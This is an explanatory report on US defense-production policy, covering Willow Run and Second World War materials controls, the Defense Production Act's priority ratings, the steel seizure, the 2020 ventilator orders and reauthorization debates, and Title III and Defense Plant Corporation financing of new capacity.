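Legal procedure caused little of the delay at Willow Run, near Detroit, the best-known new factory of the war. In January 1941 Charles Sorensen, Ford's production chief, visited the California company that had designed the B-24, a four-engine bomber. Overnight he sketched a plant that would make one bomber an hour. Sherman, in a local newspaper history, dates the government contract and the first clearing of the site to March. Ford broke ground in April, according to Mac's Motor City Garage's *Inside the Ford Willow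 Run Bomber Plant*. Henry Ford already owned the land, so the government did not have to take it.

The first complete bomber came out of Willow Run in September 1942, according to Ann Arbor District Library's *World's Largest Industrial Plant Drew Tens of Thousands to Willow Run* (1987). That was 17 months after groundbreaking. The Washtenaw Voice's *Ypsilanti’s oldest claim to fame* gives 14 months, which would put the first aircraft in about June. Either way, construction was quick for a building about a mile long with 3.5 million square feet of floor.

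Reaching the planned rate took longer than building the plant. Ford reached one bomber an hour in April 1944, when two nine-hour shifts, working six days a week, built 453 planes in 468 working hours. This was three years after groundbreaking and, if the September date is right, 19 months after the first bomber.

Some of those 19 months were spent training workers, many of whom had never worked in a factory. Nearly everyone had assumed that the workers would commute, but the government ended up building housing for them. Ford's managers complained most about design changes. Their production method depended on a fixed design, and every modification meant altering the tools on the line. The Army issued eight changes between September 1940 and December 1941, before the plant had made a plane, and more followed. Critics called the plant "Will It Run", and Senator Harry Truman, who was investigating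 war production, visited twice and was unimpressed by the explanation, according to The Henry Ford's *Willow Run Bomber Plant*.

Ford wanted the contract, so the government did not need a law to force the company to accept it. Priority access to steel and machine tools might have saved part of the 17 months. The Army could have saved some of the 19 months by freezing the design, but crews would then have flown a less capable bomber. Frequent design improvements can therefore reduce the output of a factory built around an earlier design.

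Willow Run made 6,792 complete bombers and 1,893 kits for assembly elsewhere. By September 1944 Ford was planning to build 650 a month, but the government cut the order because it now needed the longer-range B-29.

### How much the controls contributed

| Year | Munitions output (billions of dollars, 1943 costs) | Military aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| 1940 | 2.8 | 3,611 (July to December) |
| 1941 | 8.5 | 18,466 |
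| 1942 | 31.6 | 46,907 |
| 1943 | 56.4 | 84,853 |
| 1944 | 61.3 | 96,270 |

In 1951 the journalist Eliot Janeway argued that the Controlled Materials Plan had "flooded the fighting fronts with firepower". He based this on annual figures like these, in which output was far higher in 1943, with the plan, than in 1942, without it. Many later historians repeated his argument.

Landon-Lane and Rockoff ran statistical tests on monthly figures and found that the growth of total output sped up around January 1942 and slowed around December 1943, with no significant change when the Controlled Materials Plan arrived. The plan started in part in April 1943 and became compulsory in July, eight months after its announcement. By then, munitions output had already reached 86 percent of its wartime peak. Eberstadt's files suggest that he had great trouble finding experienced people to run the plan, and Nelson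 fired him before it began.

They also found signs that the metals were no longer very scarce. In the third quarter of 1943, the agencies passed on only 93 percent of the carbon steel the board had allotted them. Some agencies may have been hoarding the rest, but others had overstated their needs or found metal elsewhere. Copper output peaked in June 1943 and aluminum output in October, and both then fell because orders fell.

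Landon-Lane and Rockoff think it unlikely that firms changed their behavior as soon as they heard about the plan in November 1942, because the board had already announced several plans and firms had little reason to trust another. A manufacturer who expected rationing in eight months also had a reason to stockpile steel. The plan may still have reduced waste. At the Maritime Commission's shipyards, output per hour of labor rose by about 12 percent between July 1943 and the peak in production, though long production runs probably account for most of that gain.

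This is strong evidence against the Controlled Materials Plan as the main cause of the boom. It is much weaker evidence about the measures of 1942, because output growth sped up in the same few weeks in which Congress declared war, the services began signing huge contracts and Roosevelt created the board, so the dates can't separate their effects. The ban on passenger cars freed plants and workers faster than any price signal would have. The program cuts in the fall probably prevented some of the waste that Nathan had described, though nobody seems to have measured how much.

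Landon-Lane and Rockoff compare the mobilization to the California gold rush. The government offered to pay well for munitions and took over much of the risk of building factories, so firms and workers hurried into war production. Corporate profits after tax, in 1939 prices, rose from $6.1 billion in 1939 to $9.0 billion in 1942. On this view, output arrived late mainly because factories take time to build. Willow Run fits this explanation, since its construction began nine months before the War Production Board existed and it reached its planned rate nine months after metal rationing became compulsory.

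### Business, government and the cost of speed

Arthur Herman, a popular historian, gives business most of the credit for rearmament. Kirkus Reviews describes his 2012 book *Freedom's Forge* as an attack on the belief that a competent federal government guided the effort. According to the summary in Financial History (2012), Herman's hero, Knudsen, wanted to build a network of contractors and subcontractors from the bottom up rather than work back from a target number of planes. Sorensen's sketch of Willow Run supports Herman's view, since no official could have drawn it. But Ford built the plant for a government order, and even Herman credits the Controlled Materials Plan with matching raw materials to military orders.

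Mark Wilson treats public officials as central to the war effort. He told UNC Charlotte's *Historian’s work focuses on World War II and the power of mobilization* (2016) that they financed and supervised much of it, and that both admirers and critics of big business have neglected them. His book emphasizes government-owned, contractor-run plants and describes the two sides as reluctant and often bitter partners. Duncan finds the research impressive but the evidence more mixed than the thesis suggests. For instance, large firms dominated the main contracts, which makes it harder to play down their influence.

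The two accounts conflict less than their authors suggest. Firms built munitions plants because of government money and orders, and the firms' engineers got the plants working. Neither account shows that detailed control of materials produced most of the growth.

The economic historian Alexander Field estimates in *The decline of US manufacturing productivity between 1941 and 1948* (2023) that total factor productivity in manufacturing, the output from a given combination of labor and capital, fell by 3.7 percent a year between 1941 and 1944. It had risen by about 3 percent a year from 1929 to 1941. Firms had to switch suddenly to products they had never made, and shortages led them to hoard materials and to stop and restart their production lines.

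Many records show costs falling at individual plants, and output per munitions worker rose by more than a quarter between September 1942 and September 1943. Field (2025), in *The economic consequences of U.S. mobilization for the Second World War*, explains how the industry could still have ended up less efficient than it was at the start. The cost of a B-24 fell as workers gained experience, but when the government switched to the B-29, the cost jumped before starting to fall again.

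The calculation depends on how much better a B-29 was than a B-24, because the B-29 cost about three times as much and had no market price. Field accepts that his year-by-year wartime figures are less certain than his comparison of 1941 with 1948, which shows a smaller decline of 1.4 percent a year, but the economist Robert Gordon remains unconvinced.

If Field is right, the mobilization still achieved the government's aim of producing weapons quickly at almost any price, but it did so by using far more labor and equipment, with little help from any general gain in efficiency. The United States had some labor to spare, since unemployment was still 10.9 percent in May 1940. Landon-Lane and Rockoff found that munitions output grew fastest while many people were out of work. A country that starts a buildout close to full employment would have to take more of its workers from other production.

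## Ordering firms to put defense first: the Defense Production Act since 1950

North Korea invaded South Korea on June 25, 1950, and President Truman signed the Defense Production Act (DPA) on September 8. Congress modeled the act on its Second World War laws, as Baker explains in *From Shortages to Stockpiles* (2020). About half of it expired within three years. The core of the rest is Title I, which lets the government change the order in which a factory does its work. The government uses this power hundreds of thousands of times a year. It is much less clear whether the government can use it to make a firm produce something new. The power expires on December 11, 2026, unless Congress renews it.

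### The Korean War act

The original act had seven titles. The Congressional Research Service (2025) gives the dates on which four of them lapsed.

| Title | Powers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| I | Put defense orders first; allocate materials, services and facilities | In force |
| II | Requisition property | Lapsed June 30, 1953 |
| III | Pay for new capacity | In force |
| IV | Control prices and wages | Lapsed April 30, 1953 |
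| V | Settle labor disputes | Lapsed April 30, 1953 |
| VI | Control consumer and real estate credit | Lapsed June 30, 1953 |
| VII | Definitions, information from firms, voluntary agreements, expiry date | In force |

The titles supported one another. If the government takes steel for tanks, manufacturers make fewer cars and car prices rise, so Congress also provided price ceilings and limits on credit for car buyers. Since 1953, a President who diverts steel on a large scale has had no such tools to manage the side effects. Title I now bars wage and price controls unless Congress first authorizes them by joint resolution.

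In July 1951, ten months after the act became law, the government brought back the Controlled Materials Plan. The original plan had become compulsory nineteen months after Pearl Harbor. The revival was probably faster partly because officials could reuse a working design. The plan was meant to meet defense needs before supplying the fast-growing market for cars and household goods.

When Congress renewed Title I in 1953, it generally ended the use of these powers over the civilian market, except in certain shortages, according to the statute's notes on govinfo. The allocation power has seen little use since. Baker found only one apparent case before 2020, a standby arrangement under which airlines make aircraft available to the military.

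The rules for a new rationing system exist. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Department of Commerce agency that runs the priority system, set standards for allocation in *Revisions to Defense Priorities and Allocations System Regulations* (2014). One tool is an "allotment", which limits how much of a material a firm may use for a given purpose, much as the wartime plan did. But nobody has run such a system for 70 years, and the staff who ran the last one are gone.

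### The steel seizure of 1952

Truman already had wage and price controls when the steelworkers' union prepared to strike in the spring of 1952. The companies would not pay the wage increase a federal board had recommended unless they could raise prices by more than the government would allow. Truman seized the mills on April 8, and on June 2 the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 against him in the *Youngstown* case.

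Justice Hugo Black's opinion noted that the President could take property under two statutes, the DPA (through Title II) and the Selective Service Act of 1948. The government admitted that it had not met the conditions of either. It had called the DPA's procedure "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming" for the crisis. After the ruling, the steelworkers went on strike for 53 days.

Justice Robert Jackson argued in a separate opinion, which courts still rely on, that a President's power is strongest when Congress has authorized an action and weakest when it goes against the will of Congress. Title I authorizes rated orders, so a firm that challenges one has to argue about what the statute covers.

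Title II lapsed a year later, but the seizure power in the Selective Service Act survives as section 3816 of Title 50 of the US Code, now part of the Military Selective Service Act. The President may place an order for goods whose purchase Congress has authorized exclusively for the armed forces, and a firm capable of making them must put that order ahead of its other work. If the firm refuses, misses the deadline or will not supply the goods at a reasonable price, the President may immediately take over the plant and have a government agency run it, with fair compensation to the owner. Willful refusal can also bring up to three years in prison and a fine of up to $50,000.

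This section has no expiry date, so the government could still use it in January 1991, three months after the DPA had lapsed and shortly before war with Iraq began. President George H. W. Bush delegated the power to place these orders to his cabinet in Executive Order 12742, so the military still had a legal basis for putting its orders first.

Seizure can overcome an owner's refusal, but it adds no machines or workers to a plant already working at full capacity, and the new managers may be worse.

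### How a rated order works

The President may give an order priority if he considers it "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense". To control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, he must also find that the material is scarce, critical and essential to the national defense, and that the government cannot meet defense needs in another way without disrupting the civilian market enough to cause appreciable hardship. He does not need to make these two findings to give priority to an order for missile valves.

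Presidents have delegated almost all of this work. A contractor cannot assume that its program qualifies for ratings. BIS's guide for companies, *Defense Priorities and Allocations System (DPAS)* (2024), explains that a program in an approved category can still need written authorization.

Orders rated DO go ahead of unrated work, and orders rated DX go ahead of both. The Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Defense must approve DX ratings, which should limit the kind of inflation that devalued the ratings of 1942. But the Department of Defense uses the priority power about 300,000 times a year by Baker's count, so DO ratings are common. At a supplier that makes only munitions, a DO rating is unlikely to move a part ahead of other orders.

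A rated order must carry the rating, the required delivery date, a signature and a statement certifying that the order is for national defense. If any of these is missing, the supplier must treat the order as unrated, so it gets no priority even if the contractor that placed it was authorized to use a rating.

The supplier has 15 working days to accept or reject a DO order in writing and 10 for a DX order. Orders for emergency preparedness can set a shorter limit. A supplier may not make its acceptance conditional on finding the materials or equipment. If it cannot meet the delivery date, it must offer the earliest date it can meet. If it later falls behind, it must tell the customer at once and give a new date.

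Acceptance is the default, but the Code of Federal Regulations' *Acceptance and rejection of rated orders* (2019) requires some refusals and permits others. A supplier must turn down a DO order that would interfere with rated orders it has already accepted. Unless the Department of Commerce directs otherwise, it may also refuse an order if:

- the customer will not meet its regular terms of sale or payment
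- it does not supply the item or perform the service
- it makes the item only for its own use and has sold none for two years
- the customer, other than the US government, makes the item itself.

A firm that accepts a rated order must pass the rating on to its own suppliers. *Extension of priority ratings*, in the eCFR, the online edition of the federal regulations, gives the example of a company with a DO-rated order for a navigation system. If the company needs semiconductors for that system, it must order them with the same rating. The requirement applies only within the United States, so a foreign-owned plant in Ohio has to honor the rating, but an American company's subsidiary abroad does not.

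Section 700.18 of the regulation sets another limit, which matters more for a buildout: a contractor cannot automatically use the rating on its missile order to buy production equipment or materials for expanding its plant. It needs specific authority to rate those purchases. Officials can grant that authority, but someone has to request it early enough. Without it, the contractor can get priority for the missile's valves but not for the machine tools for a new valve line.

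If a rated order is not delivered, any firm or agency can ask the government for help, which the eCFR's *Special Priorities Assistance* describes as a service for dealing with problems as they arise. Willful violations of Title I carry a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both, and the government can ask a federal court to enforce the act. The fine is trivial for a large defense supplier, so prison and the risk of losing government business are probably stronger deterrents.

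If obeying a rated order makes a firm late for a commercial customer, Section 707 of the act bars the customer from collecting damages for the delay, even if a court later finds the order invalid. Baker reads the section as covering claims for breach of contract but not injury claims, such as one from a patient hurt by a product the firm rushed into production.

### Two orders and one machine

A machine shop with one large milling machine has accepted an order for pump housings that will take 10 working days and is due on day 10. Before the shop starts, it receives an order for missile valve bodies that will take 8 days. Changing the machine over takes so long that the shop has to finish one order before starting the other.

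| Pump order | Valve order | What the shop does | Pumps finished | Valves finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrated | DO, due day 12 | Makes the valves first | Day 18 | Day 8 |
| Unrated | DO, due day 20 | Keeps its schedule | Day 10 | Day 18 |
| DO | DO, due day 12 | Rejects day 12 and offers day 18 | Day 10 | Day 18 |
| DO | DX, due day 12 | Makes the valves first | Day 18 | Day 8 |

The second row follows from the rule that the shop has to rearrange its work only if it would otherwise miss the rated order's delivery date. Many descriptions of the act leave this rule out. A buyer who wants the valves sooner has to ask for an earlier date, but the regulation forbids using a rating to get goods before they are needed.

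If the shop has accepted two orders with the same rating and then finds that they conflict, the one with the earlier delivery date takes priority, regardless of which arrived first. This rule settles most disputes without the shop contacting federal officials, but it does not account for which weapon the military needs more.

### Can the government order a product that a firm does not make?

The shop already knew how to make valve bodies. A government that needs weapons quickly may want a car company to make missiles, and the law is unsettled on whether it can order a company to make a product it doesn't already know how to make.

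Baker, a former chief judge of the US military's highest appeals court, finds it clear that a firm must give priority to its existing contracts and to new ones within existing programs. Beyond that, he thinks the wording allows two readings. The act covers "performance under contracts or orders", which could mean existing contracts, but it also lets the President "require acceptance", which suggests new ones. Baker thinks that if Congress meant to let the government order unfamiliar products, the law should state that power clearly, though he does not conclude that the government lacks it.

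On their websites, the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) and its parent, the Department of Homeland Security, have taken the broader view that firms must accept such orders. In practice, FEMA has used the act more narrowly. According to ClimateWire, it buys goods that firms already produce and uses the act to have its orders filled first. After Hurricane Katrina, for example, a railroad supplier with a backlog quoted a 90-day wait, the kind of delay that a rating can shorten.

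The regulation lets a firm refuse an order for "an item not supplied" unless the Department of Commerce directs otherwise. It does not define how similar the ordered item must be to the firm's existing products to count as supplied. Baker asks whether a company that makes masks for carpenters "supplies" medical masks.

If the Department of Commerce overrode the refusal, a court would have to interpret the statute. The government's best argument is that the act covers any person the President finds "capable" of filling the order, and a firm can be capable of making something it has never sold. The firm could invoke the major questions doctrine, under which the Supreme Court doubts that Congress grants vast powers through ambiguous wording. After the Secretary of Defense threatened to use the act against the AI company Anthropic, Rozenshtein (2026) argued in *What the Defense Production Act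 Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic* that an order becomes harder to defend the further it goes beyond priority access to existing products. A firm could obey under protest and ask for a temporary restraining order, which a court can sometimes grant within days.

The narrower reading seems safer for planning, at least for an order to a firm in another industry. It would still leave the government considerable power. Nobody yet supplies a newly designed missile, but an established missile maker would have trouble arguing that missiles are not its business, while a lawnmower company could argue this much more convincingly. Many of the missile's parts would also come from suppliers that already make something similar.

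Few firms may ever test the point, because both sides could lose. Baker suggests this risk is why the government has never pushed the act to its limits.

### General Motors and the ventilators

The best-known attempt to order an unfamiliar product came in 2020, when hospitals feared running out of ventilators for COVID-19 patients.

| Date in 2020 | Event |
|---|---|
| January 29 | The White House sets up its coronavirus task force |
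| March 18 | President Trump finds ventilators scarce and critical, and delegates Title I powers over them to the Department of Health and Human Services |
| March 27 | Trump directs the department to require General Motors (GM) to accept and prioritize ventilator orders |
| April 8 | The department announces a contract for 30,000 ventilators by the end of August, for $489.4 million |
| Mid-April | GM ships its first ventilators |
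| End of August | GM completes the order |

Compulsion appears to have worked. The contract came 12 days after the memorandum, and the ventilators arrived on time. The White House told reporters that Trump acted because negotiations had stalled.

GM and Ventec Life Systems, a small company that already made ventilators, gave a different account. As Baker summarizes it, they were already in talks with the department and had committed to making the machines before Trump invoked the act. He concludes that the government did not ultimately use the act to require GM's production. The timing supports the companies' account. A ventilator can have about 1,750 different parts, and GM shipped its first ones about three weeks after the memorandum. It could hardly have set up a production line that quickly if it had started only after the President's order.

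The partnership also avoided the hardest legal question, which was whether a court would force a car company to make a medical device on its own. Ventec supplied a proven design, and GM supplied the factory space, purchasing and workers.

The memorandum may still have sped up the final bargaining, since the government could issue GM an order. The priority rating on the contract may also have helped GM get parts that other manufacturers wanted. No one has published a measurement of either effect, and both were probably small compared with the delay before the government acted. Ten weeks passed between the creation of the task force and the first announced contract for medical supplies under the act.

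Liability also caused delay. Baker reports that some companies hesitated to make ventilators for fear of lawsuits until Congress addressed the problem in its relief act of late March. An order to produce would not have protected a company from an injured patient's claim.

### Agreements between competitors

Two missile makers that meet to divide up a scarce supply of rocket motors risk breaking antitrust law. Section 708 of the DPA lets firms cooperate in this way under government supervision.

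Before the government can consult firms and draw up a voluntary agreement with them, the President, or an official acting for him, must find that conditions may pose a direct threat to the national defense or to its preparedness programs. The agreement can take effect only after the Attorney General finds that no less anticompetitive arrangement would reasonably achieve the same purpose. The Attorney General and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission then monitor it. A member that stayed within the agreement's terms can use it as a defense against antitrust claims and some contract claims.

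The military has long relied on two such agreements, one for cargo ships and one for tankers, according to *Overview and Application of the Defense Production Act*. They let competing shipping companies plan together for a rapid deployment. The government did not use the section in the early months of the pandemic. Baker thought uncertainty about how it fits with modern antitrust practice might have deterred officials, companies or both. FEMA did not complete an agreement for medical supplies until August 2020.

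President Trump's June 2026 memorandum on munitions contains the finding needed for this first step. It allows the government to bring missile makers and their suppliers together, but the firms remain free to decline. An agreement could do some things that a rated order cannot. Missile makers could compare their orders, which would be unwise without antitrust protection, and find waste like the crossed shipments of shell steel that the War Industries Board ended in 1918. They could also agree on a common part, so that one new production line serves several missiles.

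The gains depend on firms sharing information they normally guard. An agreement to divide up rocket motors does not increase their number, so such agreements would help most where poor coordination causes the shortage.

### Short extensions and a proposed rewrite

Congress has renewed parts of the DPA at least 53 times. The 2014 and 2019 renewals lasted five and six years, but none of the three since the 2025 lapse has lasted a full year. Congress attached the first of these to a funding law. It attached the second, which came from Senators Elizabeth Warren and Tim Scott, to the annual defense bill, according to the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren Statement on Bipartisan Reauthorization of Defense Production Act* (2025). The current extension, which appears in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), was part of the stopgap funding law that the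 President signed on September 2, according to Smith's *CR Funds Agencies at FY 2026 Levels Through Dec. 11* (2026).

At the end of November, Congress had not passed another funding law. Trapnell reports that the administration suggested extending funding to March 31, while some Democrats preferred February. If the next stopgap again includes the DPA, it will probably extend the act by another few months.

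Part of the act would survive a lapse. The Congressional Research Service lists four sections that have no expiry date, including the protection from liability and the section on voluntary agreements. Contracts the government had already made under the act would also stay valid. Officials could use the Military Selective Service Act for new military orders, as they did in 1991. Civilian emergency programs have no such substitute, so FEMA would lose more than the Department of Defense. Congress renewed the act retroactively after the lapse of 1990 and 1991, as Levin told the House subcommittee, but a supplier deciding whether to honor a rating during a lapse cannot be sure that Congress will do so again.

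H.R. 7688, the House bill that would tie Title I to declared emergencies, would also renew the act until September 30, 2031, ending this series of short extensions.

How much the emergency condition would restrict the government depends on which orders it covers. The Congressional Research Service describes it as applying to Title I generally, which would mean a peacetime missile program could not use rated orders until an emergency was declared. The wording of the U.S. House of Representatives' *DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) suggests a narrower effect. The bill inserts the condition next to the two extra findings, in the subsection on controlling the general distribution of a material in the civilian market. The separate subsection that authorizes ordinary rated orders would have no emergency requirement. If a court followed the text, a missile program could keep using DO and DX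 ratings in peacetime, and the condition would apply to civilian market controls more like the rationing of 1951.

The bill also limits such control of the civilian market to one year, plus up to 180 days if the President reports to Congress that the extension is essential. By comparison, the Controlled Materials Plan of the Second World War ran for more than two years.

Two smaller changes would affect every rated order. The bill would delete "or appropriate" from the phrase "necessary or appropriate", so the President would have to consider an order necessary, and it would raise the maximum fine from $10,000 to $100,000. The narrower wording would give firms slightly more ground to challenge an order in court, though judges rarely question a President's judgment about what national defense requires.

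By mid-August 2026 nobody had introduced a matching bill in the Senate. If H.R. 7688 does not become law before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

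## Paying for new capacity: the Defense Plant Corporation and Title III

A priority rating can move valves for a missile to the front of a supplier's queue, but the supplier may need a second production line to make enough of them. The supplier has to recover the cost of that line over ten or twenty years, and the government may stop ordering after two. In 1940 one large aircraft company turned down even a generous government loan. The government then had many war plants built and owned them itself. Today it relies on Title III of the DPA, which offers several kinds of financial help but has mostly provided grants.

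### Why firms hesitated

In May 1940 Roosevelt called for the capacity to build 50,000 planes a year. American companies had built about 30,000 between the Wright brothers' first flight and 1939, according to American Affairs' *When the Government Owned Factories*. Manufacturers feared military orders would end long before new plants had paid for themselves. Machine tool makers remembered that the War Department had abruptly canceled their contracts after the First World War. Eugene Grace, who ran Bethlehem Steel, said the extra steel plants would have "no commercial value" and that he could not justify spending stockholders' money on them.

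Hans Klagsbrunn, a government lawyer, described how a manufacturer could not get a loan without orders, get orders without a factory, or get a factory without a loan.

In June 1940, the Reconstruction Finance Corporation, the government's lending bank, offered the aircraft company Curtiss-Wright a loan at 3 percent interest for the full cost of an engine plant near Cincinnati. The company would have repaid $800 out of the price of each engine and kept the plant after the war, but it refused the offer.

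*The Public Role in Economic Transformation* (Bossie and Mason 2020) explains that the loan would have left the company in great difficulty if the promised orders had not arrived. But according to *American Affairs*, the company did not have to pledge its own credit, which should have limited its losses. The legal cap on profit, 8 percent of the contract price, may have mattered as much, because the repayments built into that price would have made the company's profit look larger than it was.

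### Five ways to share the risk

During the next two years the government tried several other arrangements. They differed mainly in who would lose money if the orders stopped.

| Remedy | How it worked | Who bore the loss if orders stopped | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency Plant Facilities contract (August 1940) | The firm borrowed and built, and the government repaid the cost over 60 months | The firm and its bank until the plant was finished and certified | The smallest program |
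| Defense Plant Corporation (August 1940) | The government paid for the plant, owned it and leased it to a firm | The government | $7.8 billion spent |
| Fast tax write-off (October 1940) | The firm deducted the plant's cost from its taxable income over five years | The firm | $6.5 billion of plant |
| Machine tool pool (December 1940) | The government promised to buy tools that found no other buyer | The government | Just under $2 billion of orders |
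| V loan (1942) | A bank lent the money, and the military guaranteed most of it | The firm first, then mostly the government | $10.3 billion of loans |

The write-off let a firm deduct 20 percent of a plant's cost each year, instead of the usual 5 percent for buildings and 10 percent for equipment. Suppose a company taxed at 40 percent puts up a $10 million building. The usual rule saves it $200,000 in tax each year, and the fast write-off saves it $800,000. The total deduction is the same under both rules, so the company gains only by getting it sooner. If orders stop in the third year, the company still owns a building it can't use and may have no profits to deduct the remaining cost from.

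Bossie and Mason think the write-off at best encouraged investment that firms would probably have made anyway, since the projects tended to be safe and have a clear use after the war. The projects were also small. Those the War Department certified averaged less than $300,000.

Under the Emergency Plant Facilities contract, the government promised to repay the firm in full, but payments started only after the firm had finished the plant and obtained a government certificate. The firm and its bank therefore carried the risk during construction. The government also had to keep enough money on hand to pay off the whole bank loan while paying the bank interest on it.

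V loans worked better as a lending program. Losses came to about 0.06 percent of the money lent, and the military earned a small net profit from its share of the fees. The share of bank lending that went to war industries rose from 6 percent in 1941 to 18 percent in 1943. But at the end of 1945, banks still provided only 7.3 percent of those industries' working capital. A guarantee to the bank also did not protect the borrower from bankruptcy.

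### The government as factory owner

Clifford Durr, the lending bank's general counsel, thought that if the government paid for the plants, it should own them. Since the government could not staff hundreds of factories quickly, he proposed leasing them to firms that knew the work. The Defense Plant Corporation, set up in August 1940 as a subsidiary of the bank, did this on a large scale. Curtiss-Wright, which had refused the loan, rented its engine plant from the corporation for a dollar a year. Lessees usually had an option to buy the plant after the war.

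The War Department, the Navy or, later, the War Production Board chose and sponsored most of the Corporation's projects, and the Corporation's lawyers wrote the leases. The journalist Eliot Janeway, who exaggerated the effect of the Controlled Materials Plan, described applications that arrived by telephone in the morning, became contracts by evening and were funded the next day. The Corporation's final report partly supports his account, since it gives 24 hours as the target for acting on a sponsor's recommendation.

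Under a "take-out agreement", the sponsoring department paid part of the construction cost at the start and promised to reimburse the Defense Plant Corporation for the rest when Congress appropriated the money. This let departments stretch their funds up to two and a half times as far, and many plants went up sooner than they otherwise would have.

Sources differ on how much the Corporation invested. Bossie and Mason report that it authorized $9.7 billion and spent $7.8 billion through 1945. American Affairs values its more than 2,300 facilities at $9.2 billion, and PBS's *Brother, Can You Spare A Billion?* puts its spending at over $9 billion. One reason for the discrepancy may be the Corporation's poor accounting. Its auditors found that nobody had fully determined how much it had invested in each plant.

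The accounts differ more on the Corporation's share of wartime plant. Bossie and Mason put it at roughly one-third of all the plant and equipment built during the war, while American Affairs puts it at about two-thirds of new private industrial capacity. The lower figure is more plausible. If the Corporation's $9.2 billion were two-thirds of the total, the rest would be $4.6 billion, less than the $6.5 billion of private plant that the tax write-off covered. American Affairs also describes that $6.5 billion as about a quarter of manufacturing investment, which implies that the total was around $26 billion and the Corporation's share about 35 percent.

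The Defense Plant Corporation's share was much higher in new or fast-growing industries. Plants it had financed produced 96 percent of the country's synthetic rubber, 90 percent of its magnesium and 71 percent of its aircraft and aircraft engines. In steel, where the technology changed little, private firms made most of the investment. The 51-plant rubber program cost about $700 million, and the government sold the plants at a small profit in the 1950s.

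The Corporation depended on standard terms to move quickly. In June 1941 its staff had an aluminum contract with Reynolds Metals ready to sign when Jesse Jones, who ran the parent bank, stopped it. Jones negotiated in person with Alcoa, which had produced all of the country's raw aluminum until then. His deal gave Alcoa most of the new capacity, and a Senate report found it "entirely too favorable" to the company.

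Less than 10 percent of the new aluminum capacity was available at the time of Pearl Harbor, which American Affairs blames on Jones's delays. That is probably too harsh, because only six months separated the first talks from the attack, and planners had relied through 1940 on Alcoa's assurances that it already had enough capacity. An accurate forecast a year earlier would have saved more time than a faster contract in June.

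### How a guaranteed price changes a firm's decision

In the machine tool pool, the government paid 30 percent of a tool's price in advance. The toolmaker returned the advance if it found a buyer; otherwise, the government paid the other 70 percent and stored the tool. Toolmakers could therefore start work before a customer had won a contract, and by one estimate this took six months off the production of a four-engine bomber. Only $23 million worth of tools went into storage, and the government later sold $21 million of that.

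The pool cost little because buyers took nearly every tool. A hypothetical example shows what happens when the market weakens. A firm is considering a $200 million plant that would make 1,000 tons a year of a metal used in missiles and electric motors. The plant would cost $60,000 per ton to run and would last ten years. The firm thinks the metal is equally likely to sell for $100,000 or $65,000 per ton. For simplicity, the example ignores interest.

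At the high price, the firm earns $40 million a year above its running costs, or $400 million over ten years, and comes out $200 million ahead. At the low price, it earns $5 million a year and ends up losing $150 million. The average result is a gain of $25 million, but many boards would not accept an even chance of losing $150 million.

The government now guarantees $85,000 per ton. The worst result becomes a gain of $50 million, so the firm builds the plant. A grant that costs the government the same on average works less well:

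| | Firm's result at $65,000 | Firm's result at $100,000 | Government pays at $65,000 | Government pays at $100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No help | Loses $150 million | Gains $200 million | 0 | 0 |
| Guaranteed price of $85,000 | Gains $50 million | Gains $200 million | $200 million | 0 |
| Grant of $100 million | Loses $50 million | Gains $300 million | $100 million | $100 million |

With the grant, the firm could still lose money, and it would receive an extra $100 million even if it needed no help. But a grant has a fixed cost, while a guarantee can become expensive years after the officials who signed it have left. If the price fell to $40,000, the government would owe $45 million a year under the guarantee.

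The government can honor the guarantee by buying the metal at $85,000 and reselling it, or by letting the firm sell it and paying the firm the difference. Both methods cost the same as long as someone else wants the metal. A missile's guidance section has no other buyer, so a commitment to buy guidance sections costs the government the full price of each one the military turns out not to need. The commitment can also tie the government to a design that engineers have since improved.

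### Aluminum and titanium in the Korean War

The DPA of 1950 gave the government a permanent version of some of these tools, and it soon used them to expand metal production. US aluminum production rose from 720,000 tons a year in 1950 to 1.5 million by 1954, according to Schadlow. That is about 20 percent growth a year. Capacity to make nitrogen, used in explosives and fertilizer, rose from 1.6 million tons in 1950 to 2.9 million in 1955.

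Aluminum capacity had grown nearly eightfold in about four years during the Second World War, but from a much smaller base. The wartime and early-1950s expansions each added roughly 800,000 tons of annual capacity. Civilian demand for aluminum was also growing in the early 1950s, so the Defense Production Act doesn't account for the whole increase in those years.

The doc.surf encyclopedia article *Defense Production Act of 1950* credits the act with a vital role in establishing the newer titanium industry. The Department of Defense provided capital and interest-free loans, and directed mining and manufacturing resources to the industry.

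### How a Title III award works

Title III now allows loans, loan guarantees, purchases, purchase commitments and subsidies. Officials can also install government-owned equipment in a private factory, a small-scale version of what the Defense Plant Corporation did. For purchases and subsidies, the text of Section 303 sets out these steps:

1. The President makes the written determination that the item is essential and that industry needs this help to supply it. Since 2014 the President has had to do this personally.
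2. The President notifies the House and Senate banking committees of the shortfall.
3. If total help for that shortfall would exceed $50 million, the government waits 30 days after notifying the committees of the proposed action.
4. Above $50 million, Congress must also pass a law authorizing the larger amount.
5. The agency signs the contract. A purchase commitment can run for up to ten years, and the government may pay more than the market price if it could not increase the supply more cheaply.

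Congress has raised the limit for particular products. It allowed $106 million for radiation-hardened electronics in 2002, then $200 million in 2003, and $85 million for high-purity beryllium in 2009. In March 2020 it suspended the limit for all products for two years.

In a declared emergency or a severe shortfall, the President can waive the first four steps, which removes most of the procedural delay. The section does not require the emergency to be related to the product. Biden used the waiver in February 2023, and Trump used it in each of a series of energy determinations in April 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service.

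Loans have stricter conditions. According to *The Defense Production Act of 1950* (Neenan and Nicastro, 2023), Congress must specifically provide for them in an appropriation, and the President must normally find "reasonable assurance" that the borrower will repay. Under a similar rule in 1940, the Reconstruction Finance Corporation could lend only to firms that private lenders had turned down, and only if the loan was sound, so few defense projects qualified. Schadlow quotes a congressman who counted one direct DPA loan and no loan guarantees between 2018 and 2024.

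Purchase commitments are also rare. Schadlow's snapshot of fiscal year 2025 shows 28 grants and no use of any other Title III tool. A commitment needs money that stays available for years, and Congress often provides DPA money through procurement accounts that expire. Many contracting offices also have little experience with the act.

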